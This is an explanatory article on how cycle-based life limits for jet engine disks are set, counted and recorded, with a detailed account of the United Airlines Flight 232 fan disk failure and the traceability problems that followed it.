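# Cycle counts and back-to-birth records for life-limited jet engine parts

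## How a disk's life is set, counted and recorded

A life-limited part is an aircraft component that must leave service at a fixed limit of flight cycles, hours or calendar time, whatever its condition. Most of an airliner's life-limited parts are inside its engines, and the disks are the most dangerous of them. A disk is a heavy metal wheel, mounted on one of the engine's shafts, that carries a ring of compressor or turbine blades around its rim. Its limit is set in flight cycles, each normally one take-off and landing. Once the disk reaches that limit, the operator has to scrap it.

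A disk may serve for decades in several engines and with several airlines, passing through repair shops in between. Its life limit protects people only if the cycle count stays with the right disk throughout. Airlines, leasing companies and parts traders therefore keep a back-to-birth record, an unbroken set of documents that accounts for a part's use from manufacture to today.

### Why a disk has a limit

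A disk holds its blades in place while turning thousands of times a minute at full power. In a large engine, each blade pulls outward on its slot with a force of tons, and the disk must carry the load from all the blades plus the pull of its own mass. A disk that bursts tends to break into a few large pieces. Certification rules require the engine casing to stop a lost blade, but a large piece of disk carries far more energy, and a casing thick enough to stop it would be too heavy to be practical. The 1990 containment guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) covers rotor blades, not disks.

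Regulators treat the escape of pieces of a failed disk as one of the most serious engine failures. Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority (DASA) lists it first among hazardous effects in *Annex B*, before toxic fumes in the cabin air and thrust in the wrong direction. IATA, the airlines' trade association, explains in *Guidance Material and Best Practices for Life-Limited Parts (LLPs) Traceability* (2020) that mandatory replacement times exist for parts whose failure could be hazardous and for which a back-up is not reasonable. A disk meets both conditions, so it has to be removed before it fails.

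A disk wears out mostly from starting and stopping. The stress from spinning rises with the square of the speed, so a disk at half speed carries a quarter of its full-speed stress. Heat adds more stress because the rim, which sits close to the hot gas, warms and expands faster than the bore, the metal around the central hole. Each flight takes the disk from rest to full thrust and back, and after enough flights a crack starts at a highly stressed spot, typically the bore, a bolt hole or a blade slot. Engineers call this low-cycle fatigue, which is cracking caused by a fairly small number of large stress swings, typically fewer than 100,000. Vibration instead causes damage through huge numbers of small swings.

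Flight hours are therefore a poor measure of a disk's age. Ten hours of steady cruise add little to it, so an aircraft that makes six short flights a day uses up its disks much faster than one that crosses an ocean once a day.

### What 14 CFR 33.70 requires

In the United States, the governing rule is section 33.70 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which took effect on 5 November 2007. The text, in FAA's *Engine life-limited parts* (2007), requires an engine maker to establish, by an FAA-approved procedure, the maximum number of flight cycles for each engine life-limited part. It also defines those parts and sets out three plans the maker must have for each one.

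The definition covers rotating parts and the main load-bearing static parts if their primary failure is "likely to result in a hazardous engine effect". Disks, hubs, shafts and spacers are the usual examples, along with high-pressure casings and engine mounts that have no back-up. A primary failure is one not caused by the failure of another part. During the rulemaking, American Airlines objected that "likely to result" was unclear and would force makers to consider failures however remote. The FAA replied in *Airworthiness Standards; Aircraft Engine Standards for Engine Life-Limited Parts* (2007) that the phrase concerns consequences. The engineer assumes that the part has failed and considers what could happen next, regardless of how often it fails. That seems right, because classifying disks as dangerous and controlling them is what has made bursts rare, so their good record is hardly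 a reason to stop classifying them that way.

American and United also objected to putting casings on the list, as did Chromalloy, a parts maker. American pointed out that ruptured cases were very rare. The FAA answered that case ruptures ranked tenth among the causes of serious engine events in data for 1982 to 1996, and that makers had been giving some casings life limits for at least a decade.

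Paragraph (a) of the rule requires an engineering plan covering the analysis, tests and service experience needed to remove each part from service before it becomes a hazard. The FAA's *Guidance Material for Aircraft Engine Life-Limited Parts Requirements* (advisory circular AC 33.70-1, 2009) gives the details. The circular is not binding, but it describes a chain of calculations that the FAA will accept as a method.

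The maker starts with a flight profile, which plots engine power against time from start-up to shutdown. From this it calculates rotor speeds, pressures and temperatures inside the engine, allowing for hot days and for deterioration between overhauls. It uses those figures to calculate each part's temperature throughout the flight, then uses the speeds and part temperatures to calculate the stresses. It combines the stresses with results from fatigue tests of the same material to calculate the part's life in flights. The FAA may approve a lower number, and it can apply a safety factor if it has less confidence in the maker's methods. The approved number becomes the mandatory retirement life, which the maker must publish in the Airworthiness Limitations Section of the engine's manual. Even a part that would outlast any aircraft must be listed there, because the entry requires operators to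 record the part's use.

Everything in that chain depends on the flight profile. A maker can assume the most damaging value for every variable, which leaves little to validate. It can also model real flights more closely, which usually yields a longer life, but then it has to keep checking that airlines fly the way it assumed. The FAA warns that usage may change when an engine changes owner. Other parts also affect the disk. A heavier blade puts more load on the disk that holds it, and a new seal can alter the flow of cooling air.

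Paragraph (b) requires a manufacturing plan, which fixes the production steps that the part's life depends on so that nobody changes them without engineering approval. In the FAA's example of drilled holes, the plan for an ordinary flange bolt hole may need only a reference to the standard drilling specification. An air hole near the rim may reach its required life only if the shop cold-expands the hole after drilling, in which case the plan must require that step too. The plan may also specify traceability records for each part.

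The service management plan, under paragraph (c), does the same for maintenance. It sets limits on repair, specifies the damage a shop may leave unrepaired, and requires the operator to keep service records traceable to a particular engine and part. The FAA's draft would have required the maker to define the repair processes. Rolls-Royce objected that makers might then have to make every repair process available to the market, and the FAA changed the wording so that the plan covers only the limitations to repair.

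The FAA describes the plans as a closed loop, which is fair as long as information comes back from service. If operators fly harder than the engineering plan assumed and nobody reports it, the published limit stays the same even though the disk's safe life is shorter.

### The crack that sets the number

The FAA defines a rotating part's life limit as the minimum number of flight cycles needed to start a crack about 0.030 inch long by 0.015 inch deep (roughly 0.76 by 0.38 millimetres). A disk reaches this limit well before it would burst.

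"Minimum" has a statistical meaning here because identical disks under identical loads can have widely different fatigue lives. AC 33.70-1 allows a risk of either one cracked part in 1,000 or one in 740. Engineers call the life at the first risk level the B.1 life. The second level comes from the normal curve, where about 0.135% of cases fall more than three standard deviations below the average. So if 1,000 sound disks of one design all flew to the limit, about one would have a crack of the defined size, and the rest would be scrapped without one.

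Disks are expensive, but 999 good ones are scrapped to catch one bad one because nobody knows which one is bad. Inspectors look for cracks, but a shop has to take the engine apart to reach a disk properly. The chance of finding a crack depends on its size and direction, how clean the surface is and, according to the FAA, the inspector's eyesight, attention span and training. A missed crack grows with every flight. For these reasons, a clean inspection does not extend a rotating part's life limit, and a cracked rotor may not go back into service. The FAA (2025) lets some airlines with good reliability records lengthen the time between engine overhauls, but this extension does not apply to life-limited parts.

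The rules are less strict for pressure casings. Their limit may include part of the time a crack takes to grow, provided the maker has verified the growth calculation by experiment and inspections are mandatory wherever the limit depends on finding cracks.

The fatigue calculation historically assumed that each part was free of flaws, such as a foreign particle from the melt or a patch of metal overheated by a machine tool. Such flaws do occur, and a disk that has one may crack long before its limit, so retiring disks at that limit does little to prevent these failures. The disk that burst on United Airlines Flight 232 in 1989 had not reached its limit of 18,000 cycles. According to the FAA, flaws from material, manufacturing or maintenance caused about 1.2 uncontained engine failures per 10 million flights between 1984 and 1989, or roughly three a year. When the FAA wrote the 2007 rule,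 manufacturing flaws alone accounted for about 40% of recent rotor cracking and failure events.

Section 33.70 therefore added a duty to perform damage tolerance assessments, which assume that a flaw may be present. The engineer normally treats the flaw as a sharp crack from the first flight, estimates how common and how large such flaws are, calculates how fast they would grow, and allows for the chance that an inspection finds them in time. The result is a probability of failure, which the engineer compares with a target. The FAA says that because some inputs are uncertain, this probability serves to compare designs and does not predict how many disks will burst. Where there is too little data for such a calculation, AC 33.70-1 provides a simpler test for surface damage. A rotating part that already has a crack of the defined size must survive another 3,000 flight cycles or half its certified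 life, whichever is less, so a disk with a 20,000-cycle limit must survive another 3,000.

Makers press certain turbine disks from nickel powder, a process that always leaves tiny ceramic particles and pores where cracks can start. Under FAA's *Fatigue Life of Nickel Powder Rotating Life-Limited Parts* (2023), the maker calculates a separate life for each way a crack can start and declares the lowest as the disk's life.

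The one-in-1,000 figure is the chance that a sound disk flown on the assumed flights will have a small crack, not the chance that it will burst.

### Counting the use

In the simplest case, a part's remaining life is its life limit minus its cycles since new, which are all the flight cycles it has accumulated since manufacture. On the Honeywell TFE731, a business-jet engine, disks last between 3,000 and 20,000 cycles and cost $60,000 to $200,000 each, according to Duncan Aviation's *How to Track Life Limits for Honeywell TFE731 Internal Components*. Disks may not exceed their limits. The engine's turbine blades have limits in hours instead of cycles, from 1,400 to 12,000.

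The cycle count belongs to the part, not the engine. StandardAero's *PT6A-60A (BS 1024) ESN* (2026), a parts list for one small turboprop engine, gives four different counts for its seven rotating parts, from 2,890 to 7,427 cycles, presumably because shops have replaced some of the parts.

In the same list, each flight counts as 1.5 cycles for the two power turbine disks. One of these disks has made 2,890 flights, which count as 4,335 cycles and leave 25,665 of its 30,000-cycle limit. At 1.5 cycles per flight, the remainder allows 17,110 more flights, though a hurried buyer could mistake the 25,665 cycles for flights.

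It gets worse when two lists follow different conventions. On a list for another engine of the same model, StandardAero's *PT6A-60A (BS 1024) ESN* (2025), the column headed "cycles since new" appears to hold the figure after multiplication. It gives 12,783 for one power turbine disk, which is exactly 1.5 times the 8,522 cycles of several neighbouring parts. Both lists subtract correctly. But someone who brought the 2025 convention to the 2026 list would take 2,890 as the full charge and credit the disk with 27,110 remaining cycles, 1,445 too many. (The two lists also print the impeller's part number as 3036973 and 3036793. These may be two different parts or one typing slip.)

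The manufacturer defines what counts as a cycle. For the PT6A-140, another engine in the family, a full cycle means starting the engine, flying and shutting it down, according to AviationPros' *Pratt & Whitney Canada Receives Transport Canada Approval for Significant Cycle Limit*. If the pilot leaves the engine running between flights, that is an abbreviated cycle. Two abbreviated cycles used to equal one full cycle for the power turbine disk, but Wings, a Canadian aviation magazine, reported that the number had risen to five. The same thousand abbreviated cycles that once counted as 500 full cycles would now count as 200.

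Several versions of an airliner engine can share the same hardware and differ only in thrust rating, the maximum thrust the control unit allows. According to Aircraft Commerce, the CFM56-5B has nine versions, rated from 21,600 to 32,000 pounds of thrust, and an airline can move a worn engine from the large A321 to a smaller Airbus and run it at a lower rating. A disk lasts longer under less stress, so one part number may have a different life limit at each rating.

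An illustrative example shows how the counts combine. Suppose a disk has flown at two ratings:

| | High thrust | Low thrust |
|---|---|---|
| Life limit, flight cycles | 15,000 | 20,000 |
| Flight cycles flown | 6,000 | 8,000 |
| Share of life used | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The fraction of a disk's life used at each thrust rating is the number of cycles flown at that rating divided by the rating's limit, and the disk's consumed life is the sum of these fractions. For example, a disk with limits of 15,000 cycles at high thrust and 20,000 at low thrust that has flown 6,000 cycles at high thrust and 8,000 at low thrust has used 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 of its life. The remaining 0.2 allows 0.2 × 15,000 = 3,000 more cycles at high thrust, or 0.2 × 20,000 = 4,000 at low thrust. This method, called Miner's rule, relies on the approximation that damage adds up linearly, regardless of the order in which the cycles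 were flown.

Subtracting the disk's 14,000 flights from either limit gives the wrong remaining life. The low-thrust limit of 20,000 seems to leave 6,000 flights, which is 2,000 more than the disk has. The high-thrust limit seems to leave only 1,000, which would lead the owner to retire the disk too early. If the records show the total but no longer show the split between ratings, the fraction of life consumed could be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.93. The safe course is then to assume the worst and treat the disk as having 1,000 high-thrust cycles left, which sacrifices two-thirds of its remaining life.

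Maintenance software can do the same calculation by converting old cycles into current ones. IFS's *Prorated life limits* gives an example for its Maintenix program in which 5,000 cycles at 27,000 pounds of thrust become 7,500 at 24,000 pounds. The program needs a separate counter for each thrust rating. IFS warns that its older flight message format does not carry usage by rating, so the method does not work for airlines that still use that format.

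The permitted method varies by engine, and operators must use the one in the manufacturer's manual. The FAA (1996) agreed that fatigue lives on some CFM56-3 engines depend on the thrust rating, while IATA notes that on other engines the limit is the same at every rating. Some manufacturers' formulas account for the severity of operations and the environment, so a part's cycle count may be higher or lower than its number of landings. Some engines have special ratings for continuing a flight after another engine has failed, and each use of such a rating may add a fixed number of extra cycles to the count.

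The limit can depend on the kind of flight. For one turbine disk of the Rolls-Royce Tay 650-15, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Rolls-Royce Deutschland Ltd & Co KG Turbofan Engines* (2016) sets a limit of 23,000, 21,000, 18,000 or 14,250 cycles, depending on which of four flight profiles the operator flies. An operator that changes profile, or moves the disk to another engine model, has 30 days to recalculate.

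With any of these methods, the current engine's rating is not enough to determine how much life a disk has left. For this reason, the FAA had to reissue the inspection order in *Airworthiness Directives; International Aero Engines AG Turbofan Engines* (2022) to clarify when operators should inspect disks that had earlier run in high-thrust V2500 engines but were now in low-thrust ones.

### One disk from manufacture to scrap

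The two main documents in a disk's file are the status sheet and the release certificate. The status sheet, which mechanics also call a disk sheet, is the signed list of an engine's life-limited parts. The form that IATA recommends identifies the engine and its thrust rating, then gives each part's name, part number, serial number and hours, its cycles and life limit at every rating it has flown, and the cycles left at the current rating. On a release certificate, an approved organisation certifies that a part is new or that it has repaired the part properly. The certificate is FAA Form 8130-3 in the United States and EASA Form 1 in Europe. Its remarks may include the part's life status, but it mainly records the part's condition and the work a shop has done. The history of how the part accumulated its cycles is elsewhere in the file.

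At the factory, a turbine disk receives a serial number and a birth document showing that it starts with zero cycles. If the disk ships inside a new engine, this document is the engine maker's data submittal, which lists the disk by part and serial number. A spare disk gets its own release certificate. Subcontractors make many disks and deliver them to the engine maker in batches without individual tags, so IATA accepts other delivery papers from the engine maker as long as they identify the exact part and confirm that it is new.

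When a mechanic installs the disk, the operator opens an entry in the disk's operational history, or on-off log. The entry records the date, the aircraft's registration, the engine's position and thrust rating, and the hours and cycles of both aircraft and engine at installation. A spare disk arrives with its release certificate, and a used disk also needs its earlier history.

The entry closes with the same readings, taken when the disk is removed. The disk has no meter of its own, so its use in that engine is calculated by subtraction. If the engine had 12,000 cycles when the disk went in and 15,500 when it came out, the disk's count rises by 3,500. An error in the engine's count therefore causes the same error in the count of every life-limited part inside.

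A shop visit produces a status sheet for the engine as it arrives, another as it leaves, and a release certificate for any work on the disk. The two sheets allow a cross-check, because both should list the disk if it stayed in the engine. If the shop moved the disk to another engine, its entry on the old engine's arrival sheet should agree with its entry on the new engine's departure sheet.

When a disk is sold, the seller issues a sheet showing its status on the day it leaves the seller's fleet and hands over the operational history for the years it operated the disk. Together, the histories from all the operators make up the back-to-birth record, which goes further than regulators usually require. The buyer will also want an incident and accident clearance statement for the engine or aircraft the disk came from. IATA says that no regulation requires this statement and that it adds nothing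 to the part's airworthiness, but a disk without the expected papers is hard to sell.

Gaps and errors in these records have ordinary causes. A leasing company may ferry an aircraft between storage sites while no airline is keeping its records, an operator may go bankrupt and leave nobody to sign, or a shop may enter the wrong cycle count and close the job before anyone notices. IATA suggests a remedy for each case, such as a log of the ferry flights or a signed letter explaining the error and the correction. These remedies are sensible, but each replaces a record made at the time with a statement made afterwards.

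IATA wanted all events after the end of 2020 recorded in one standard electronic file, but exempted earlier events. A committee has since been revising the guide. The Aviation Suppliers Association's *Committee Updates for Guidance Material and Best Practices for Life-Limited Parts* (2025) includes a proposal to list the dates when various voluntary statements came into use and to advise readers not to ask for a statement dated before that type of statement existed.

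When the disk reaches its limit, the operator removes it, and the last line of its history shows no life remaining. European rules then class it as unsalvageable and require whoever holds it to keep it apart from usable parts and remove it permanently from the supply system. IATA's template lists thirteen reasons for making an entry, including production, repair and lease return. The list doesn't include scrapping, so the disk's final entry is an ordinary removal.

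## United 232: a disk that burst within its limit

On 19 July 1989 a fan disk burst in the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10. The disk had flown 15,503 cycles of its 18,000-cycle life limit. Its cycle count seems to have been correct, and shops had inspected it six times. Investigators tried to establish which batch of titanium it came from so that airlines could remove other disks made of the same metal, but the manufacturer's records listed two different batches.

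### The accident

Flight 232 left Denver for Chicago with 285 passengers and 11 crew. Just over an hour after take-off, the crew heard a loud bang. The DC-10 has an engine under each wing and a third in the tail. The large fan at the front of the tail engine had broken apart.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *United Airlines Flight 232, McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10* (1990), fragments cut the pipes of two hydraulic systems in the tail, and the engine's break-up wrecked the third. A DC-10's main control surfaces all depend on hydraulic pressure and have no manual back-up. The pilots steered by changing the thrust of the two wing engines, helped by an off-duty DC-10 training pilot who had been sitting in first class.

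The aircraft reached Sioux City, Iowa, 44 minutes after the burst. It came down at about 215 knots, hit the runway with its right wing tip, broke up and caught fire. The official count is 111 dead and 185 survivors, but one of the survivors died of his injuries 31 days later. Other pilots later tried the same approach in a simulator, and the NTSB concluded that a safe landing had been virtually impossible.

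The engine was a CF6-6, made by General Electric (GE). Its first-stage fan disk was a 370-pound titanium forging about 32 inches across. About a third of the rim broke away and went through the steel ring around the fan. GE had designed the ring to absorb roughly the energy of one lost blade. Searchers recovered the disk from cornfields near Alta, Iowa, in October, three months after the crash.

### The count and the limit

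The aircraft had accumulated 16,997 cycles, the engine 16,899 and the disk 15,503. The engine and disk counts differ because the disk had served in other engines before United fitted it to this one in July 1988. At that point the engine had 16,139 cycles and the disk had 14,743. Both counts then rose by 760.

Investigators used the fracture surface as a rough check on the disk's recorded number of flights. Each time a large load opens a fatigue crack, the crack advances slightly and leaves a fine ridge, called a striation. Investigators measured the spacing of the striations at different distances from the start of the crack and used the resulting curve to estimate how many there were in total. The estimate was close to the recorded number of flights.

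The number of striations reflects only the flights since the crack began, so the totals would also match if the records had lost some early flights and the crack had started late by the same number. That would be quite a coincidence, and GE's separate calculation of crack growth was also consistent with a crack that started the first time the disk came under load. The count was therefore probably about right, and the disk had probably been cracked for almost its whole life.

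The limit came from a calculation GE presented to the FAA during the engine's certification. GE predicted that a disk free of defects would fly at least 54,000 cycles before a crack started. The FAA divided this by three to get 18,000. Nobody had reported a cracking problem with this type of disk, and shortly before the accident GE had applied to raise the limit to 20,000. Some airlines were storing disks they had retired near 18,000 cycles, hoping to use them again.

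Dividing the calculated life by three leaves a generous margin for variation among sound disks but gives little protection against a flaw. The NTSB splits a part's life into the cycles needed to start a crack and the cycles needed for that crack to grow until the part breaks. GE had calculated only the cycles needed to start a crack, and a flaw can reduce that number to zero.

### Hard alpha

The flaw in this disk was a spot of hard alpha, which is titanium made hard and brittle by absorbing too much nitrogen while molten. The nitrogen can come from a furnace leak, contaminated raw material or a poor weld. Hard alpha melts at a much higher temperature than the alloy around it, so it can stay solid when the alloy is melted.

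Titanium makers therefore melt the metal more than once, in a vacuum, to give such pieces more time to dissolve. GE's specification for this disk required two melts. GE was changing to three in 1971, and according to the suppliers' records, the disk came from the last double-melted batch used for its type. A third melt reduces the number of flaws but doesn't eliminate them. In July 1983, a compressor disk of triple-melted titanium burst in a CFM56 engine after 256 cycles, and investigators found hard alpha in the fracture.

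The flaw in the United disk was at the surface of the bore, close to the most highly stressed part of the disk. It included a cavity 0.055 inch long and 0.015 inch deep (about 1.4 by 0.4 millimetres). When the disk left the factory, the cavity was already as deep as the crack that now defines the end of a rotor's life, and nearly twice as long. The NTSB concluded that the brittle metal around the cavity cracked during the disk's first runs at full thrust.

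The disk had passed four inspections before it entered service. TIMET, listed in the records as the titanium supplier, had tested the metal with ultrasound, and GE had tested the forging the same way. Ultrasound reflects well from a crack or void, but poorly from hard alpha that blends gradually into the surrounding metal. GE had also etched the surface with acid, which makes differences in the metal visible, but did so before removing the last 0.15 inch or so of metal from the bore. The final factory inspection, with fluorescent dye, also found nothing.

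The NTSB believed the cavity was full or nearly full of hard alpha during the ultrasonic test, and that the brittle material came out later, during final machining or shot peening (blasting the surface with small pellets to toughen it). It concluded that an acid etch of the finished disk would have revealed the flaw. Other engine makers had etched finished titanium parts for years, but GE had not, partly because it feared the acid would remove too much of the surface.

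### The crack that six inspections missed

In service, the main safeguard against an early crack was fluorescent penetrant inspection. A worker cleans the disk and coats it with an oily dye, which seeps into any crack. The worker then washes off the excess and dusts the surface with a powder that draws the trapped dye back out. An inspector looks for a glow under ultraviolet light. Shops inspected the United disk this way in 1972, 1973, 1976, 1978, 1982 and 1988, and accepted it each time.

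United inspected the disk in 1988 at its San Francisco overhaul shop, 760 cycles before the burst. The accident report dates the inspection to February in some places and April in others. A stain on the fracture surface probably marks the edge of the crack on that day, because the NTSB knew of nothing in normal operation that could have caused it. The stained area was 0.476 inch long at the surface, and GE's crack growth calculation gave a crack length of 0.498 inch. United calculated a smaller crack, but the NTSB considered United's figures for loads and material properties unrealistic.

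United also suggested that shot peening had squeezed the surface so tightly that the dye could not enter. Chemists then found compounds from the dye fluid on the fracture surface and ruled out engine oil as their source. United looked for other peened parts with large cracks that the dye could not reveal, but could obtain only parts with small cracks. This evidence makes the peening theory hard to maintain, at least for the last inspection. The earlier inspections leave more room for doubt. GE's calculation suggests that the crack was already large enough to find at several of them, but the unusual metal around its starting point may have made it harder to see.

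Nobody established exactly why the 1988 inspection missed the crack. In United's shop the disk hung from a sheathed cable that ran through the bore and covered part of the surface where the crack was. To turn the disk, the inspector had to stop and jerk it upward. He may not have turned it far enough, or powder falling from the cable may have hidden the crack. He may also have given the bore only a quick look, because cracks were rare there, whereas the area around the blade slots often glowed. Inspectors generally worked alone, and the process made little provision for a second person to check their work.

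The crack grew to about half an inch over 14,743 flights, then reached 1.24 inches and broke the disk after 760 more.

GE's manual required a dye inspection whenever a shop separated the disk from the fan module, rather than after a fixed number of flights. Across the fleet, that separation happened about every 2,500 cycles. United had also set a 14,000-hour threshold for the first inspection. After that inspection, a disk in a trouble-free engine could in theory have stayed in the engine until it reached its life limit.

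The NTSB found that the probable cause was "inadequate consideration given to human factors limitations" in the inspection and quality control procedures at United's engine shop, which led inspectors to miss the crack. One board member, Jim Burnett, dissented. He listed GE's manufacture of a defective disk as the first cause, followed by United's failure to detect the crack and the design of an aircraft whose controls one burst disk could disable.

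United's inspection was the last chance to prevent the burst, so it is fair to name it as a cause. But the life limit took no account of defective metal, which left the inspector to catch any defect. GE had reason to know that such defects occurred, because in 1970 and 1971 it had sent teams to its titanium suppliers after parts containing hard alpha broke apart. *United Airlines Flight 232, N1819U*, the FAA's later review of the accident, explains that regulators and industry let double-melted disks stay in service because they trusted inspections to find any flaw in time. It lists that trust among the flawed assumptions behind the crash.

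A lower life limit would have been a poor remedy. A limit of 15,000 cycles would have retired this disk before it burst, but only by luck, and it would not have prevented the burst at 256 cycles. The NTSB instead asked the FAA to require damage tolerance assessments, with inspection intervals based on how fast a crack would grow. Section 33.70 now requires such assessments, though another disk with a flaw in its metal burst within its limit on American Airlines Flight 383 in 2016.

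### Two disks numbered MPO 00385

Titanium makers number each batch of melted metal, called a heat. If one disk contains a flaw from the melt, other disks from the same heat may contain similar flaws. After the crash, GE therefore had to find every disk made from the same heat as the one that burst.

The suppliers' records gave a clear history. Titanium Metals Corporation of America (TIMET) melted heat K8283 on 23 February 1971 and sold it to the Aluminum Company of America (ALCOA) as a billet, a long round bar. ALCOA cut the billet into eight blanks of about 700 pounds each and forged them into rough disks. It numbered the disks MPO 00381 to MPO 00388, using serial numbers GE had provided. The disk that burst was MPO 00385.

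GE's files did not match this history. They had no record of disk 00381 but listed two disks numbered 00385. GE's computerised list of critical rotating parts, which gave the heat number for each part, also included 00385 twice. One entry gave heat K8283 and the other gave heat 704233, which belonged to a different company, Reactive Metals Incorporated (RMI).

GE had rejected one of the two disks before it began machining the other:

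| Date | The rejected disk | The disk that later burst |
|---|---|---|
| June 1971 | GE detects a suspicious ultrasonic signal and rejects the disk | No GE record yet |
| September 1971 | No record; should be in storage | Enters production and passes the ultrasonic test |
| 11 December 1971 | No record; should be in storage | GE completes the disk |
| 7 January 1972 | GE sends it to an outside laboratory, CONAM | Already sent for engine assembly |
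| 22 January 1972 | At CONAM | Leaves GE inside a new engine |
| 31 January 1972 | Returns to GE | With the aircraft maker, Douglas |
| 1 November 1972 | GE reportedly cuts it up | In airline service |

The NTSB ruled out the possibility that someone had mixed up the two disks and sent the rejected one to an airline. CONAM had found a signal at the same distance from the edge and the same clock position as GE had in June, though at a somewhat different depth, so the disk at CONAM was the one GE had rejected. While it was there, the other disk left GE in an engine. The signal was also far from where the fatal crack began in the bore.

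GE cut up the rejected disk and found no flaw. In its 1971 ultrasonic testing, GE had therefore rejected an apparently sound disk and accepted one with hard alpha in its bore.

None of this explains how two disks came to have the same number. If somebody misread or mis-stamped 00381 as 00385, all eight forgings would be accounted for, and both disks numbered 00385 would come from heat K8283. But ALCOA's files contained no sign that it had shipped two disks with the same number, and a stamping error would not explain the entry for heat 704233.

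That entry was worrying because RMI had melted the heat first in a vacuum and then under argon. In 1970 a fan disk made from argon-remelted RMI titanium had burst on a DC-8 taking off from Rome. The FAA then restricted such metal in critical rotating parts, and GE stopped accepting it for those parts. If the United disk had come from heat 704233, it would have been made of metal that GE no longer allowed in disks.

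ALCOA's stock records count strongly against this. They show that ALCOA had the RMI billet in stock while it was forging the GE disks, but did not cut the billet until March 1972, two months after the United disk had left GE in an engine. Three of the pieces cut from it were the right weight for a fan disk, but ALCOA recorded every forging from the heat as an airframe part. In GE's files, no other titanium part between 1969 and 1990 had that heat number. The second entry therefore looks like a clerical error, though nobody found out how a real heat number from ALCOA's stock got onto GE's list.

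### What the chemistry could settle

TIMET told investigators that the burst disk might not contain its titanium. It had processed its titanium in Nevada with high-sulfur water from Lake Mead and cleaned it with phosphoric acid, so the metal should contain more sulfur and phosphorus than other companies' titanium. Some of the disks contained less than TIMET expected.

The NTSB arranged a blind test of the trace elements in all seven surviving disks (the burst one and the six others that GE had recalled). Investigators coded samples from the bore and rim of each disk and sent them to GE, ALCOA, TIMET and RMI. The four companies measured the samples without knowing which disk each came from. The investigators then decoded and shared the results.

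The trace elements suggested at least two groups of disks. Disks 00383, 00384 and 00387 resembled one another, and so did 00382, 00385, 00386 and 00388. The companies disagreed about the reason. TIMET and GE said that TIMET had not produced the four disks in the second group. RMI said that all seven could come from one heat, because trace elements vary within a heat. It added that its own heat 704233 contained no recycled scrap and could not have produced the disks that contained phosphorus and sulfur particles. ALCOA saw two groups but thought the data were insufficient to explain them.

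The coding protected the measurements from bias, but the companies knew which disk was which when they interpreted the results. TIMET and RMI each interpreted them in a way that cleared itself. GE's agreement with TIMET gives TIMET's view some support, though GE had its own interest in the outcome.

Two other details in the report weakly support the idea of separate heats. Disk 00388 also contained hard alpha, and disk 00382 had patches of uneven composition. Together with the burst disk, that puts all three disks with confirmed chemical flaws in the same group of four. This would happen by chance about one time in nine.

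The order of the serial numbers is also odd. ALCOA had numbered the blanks from the top of the billet to the bottom, so if the composition had changed gradually along a single billet, neighbouring numbers should fall into the same group. Instead the two groups are interleaved. But this assumes that each number stayed with the right blank, which was one of the things in doubt.

Investigators who visited ALCOA saw how forgings could be mixed up. At times the forgings sat unmarked in groups on pallets, identified only by the accompanying paperwork, which workers had to separate from the metal during heating and forging. By then ALCOA had not made fan disks for GE for many years, so the visit was at best indirect evidence about practices in 1971. Apart from the chemistry, the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had misidentified disk 00385.

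The NTSB concluded that it could not determine whether the seven disks came from one heat or several. Older documents might have settled the question. ALCOA had been required to give GE test results for the forgings, but investigators could not find the results, and no rule required anyone to keep them for so long. GE also had no record of receiving the forgings.

### A recall that depended on the records

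In September 1989, before these questions were settled, the FAA issued AD 89-20-01, an airworthiness directive, which is a binding order to inspect, modify or remove parts already in service. The directive followed a GE service bulletin and selected disks by serial number. Searchers had not yet found the burst disk, so the selection depended on records GE and its suppliers had made about 18 years earlier.

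| Category | Disks | Why GE selected them | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 6 | Same heat as the burst disk, according to ALCOA's records | GE had already recalled them |
| II | 52 | Made with some of the same raw material | First ultrasonic check by 21 November 1989, full check or removal by 1 April 1990 |
| III | 213 | Made from other double-melted titanium | First check by 4 February 1990, then at least every 500 cycles until a full check or removal by the end of 1990 |

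The first check could take place with the engine largely assembled, but for the full check a shop had to remove the disk and immerse it in liquid.

This order of priority makes sense if the heat numbers are right. But suppose GE's files had the wrong heat number for a disk from the same billet as the one that burst. If the files placed it in another double-melted heat, it would fall into Category III and could fly unchecked until February 1990. If they placed it in an unrelated triple-melted heat, the directive would not cover it.

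The NTSB likewise warned that if the seven disks came from different heats, the records of a large number of GE disks were suspect. In that case, the FAA could not be sure that every disk made from the same billet as the burst disk had been removed from service, and some double-melted disks might be listed as triple-melted.

The duplicated serial number did not directly harm the recall, because GE had cut up one of the disks and the other had burst. The missing disk 00381 is more troubling. GE had destroyed it in 1972 if it was the rejected disk under the wrong number, but otherwise one of the eight forgings from the billet may have gone into service under a number that nobody knew to look for.

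On 18 June 1990, before finishing its report, the Board wrote to the FAA to warn it about the categories. The letter, NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1990), explains that the Category I disks might come from two or more heats, in which case GE might have sorted Categories I and II incorrectly. The Board also questioned the ultrasonic checks, which could not properly examine the front corner of the bore, where the stress is highest. A surface crack there, just too small for the first check to detect, could grow to a critical size in significantly fewer than 500 cycles. Placing a disk from the bad billet in Category III was therefore less safe than placing it in Category I would have been.

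The inspections found few flaws. By the November 1989 deadline, shops had checked the 37 Category II disks still in service, and all passed. They sent four Category III disks back to GE, which confirmed anomalies in two. GE also promised to replace every disk in both categories within 1,500 cycles of that disk's full check.

The FAA added 50 serial numbers to the list in November 1989, after determining that those disks had been made by the same process as the one that burst. On 2 July 1990 GE issued another service bulletin, which covered 119 more fan disks forged by ALCOA. GE said informally that it wanted to verify the quality of any ALCOA disks affected by recordkeeping errors during manufacture.

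Choosing disks by forging company was better once the heat numbers were in doubt, because a clerk could easily have written down the wrong heat for a disk that ALCOA had forged but was less likely to have recorded the wrong company. It also meant inspecting many disks that were probably sound.

Airlines must follow an airworthiness directive but not a manufacturer's service bulletin, so the Board asked the FAA to make the inspection of the 119 disks mandatory. In May 1991 a directive added an eddy current inspection, which finds cracks by the way they disturb an electric current in the metal. In June the FAA issued AD 91-15-03, which brought more first-stage fan disks into the inspection programme. These were probably the ALCOA disks, although the FAA review does not identify them. A rule in the Federal Register (2000) later required airlines to inspect every CF6-6 first-stage fan disk with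 both dye and eddy current each time a shop had it fully disassembled.

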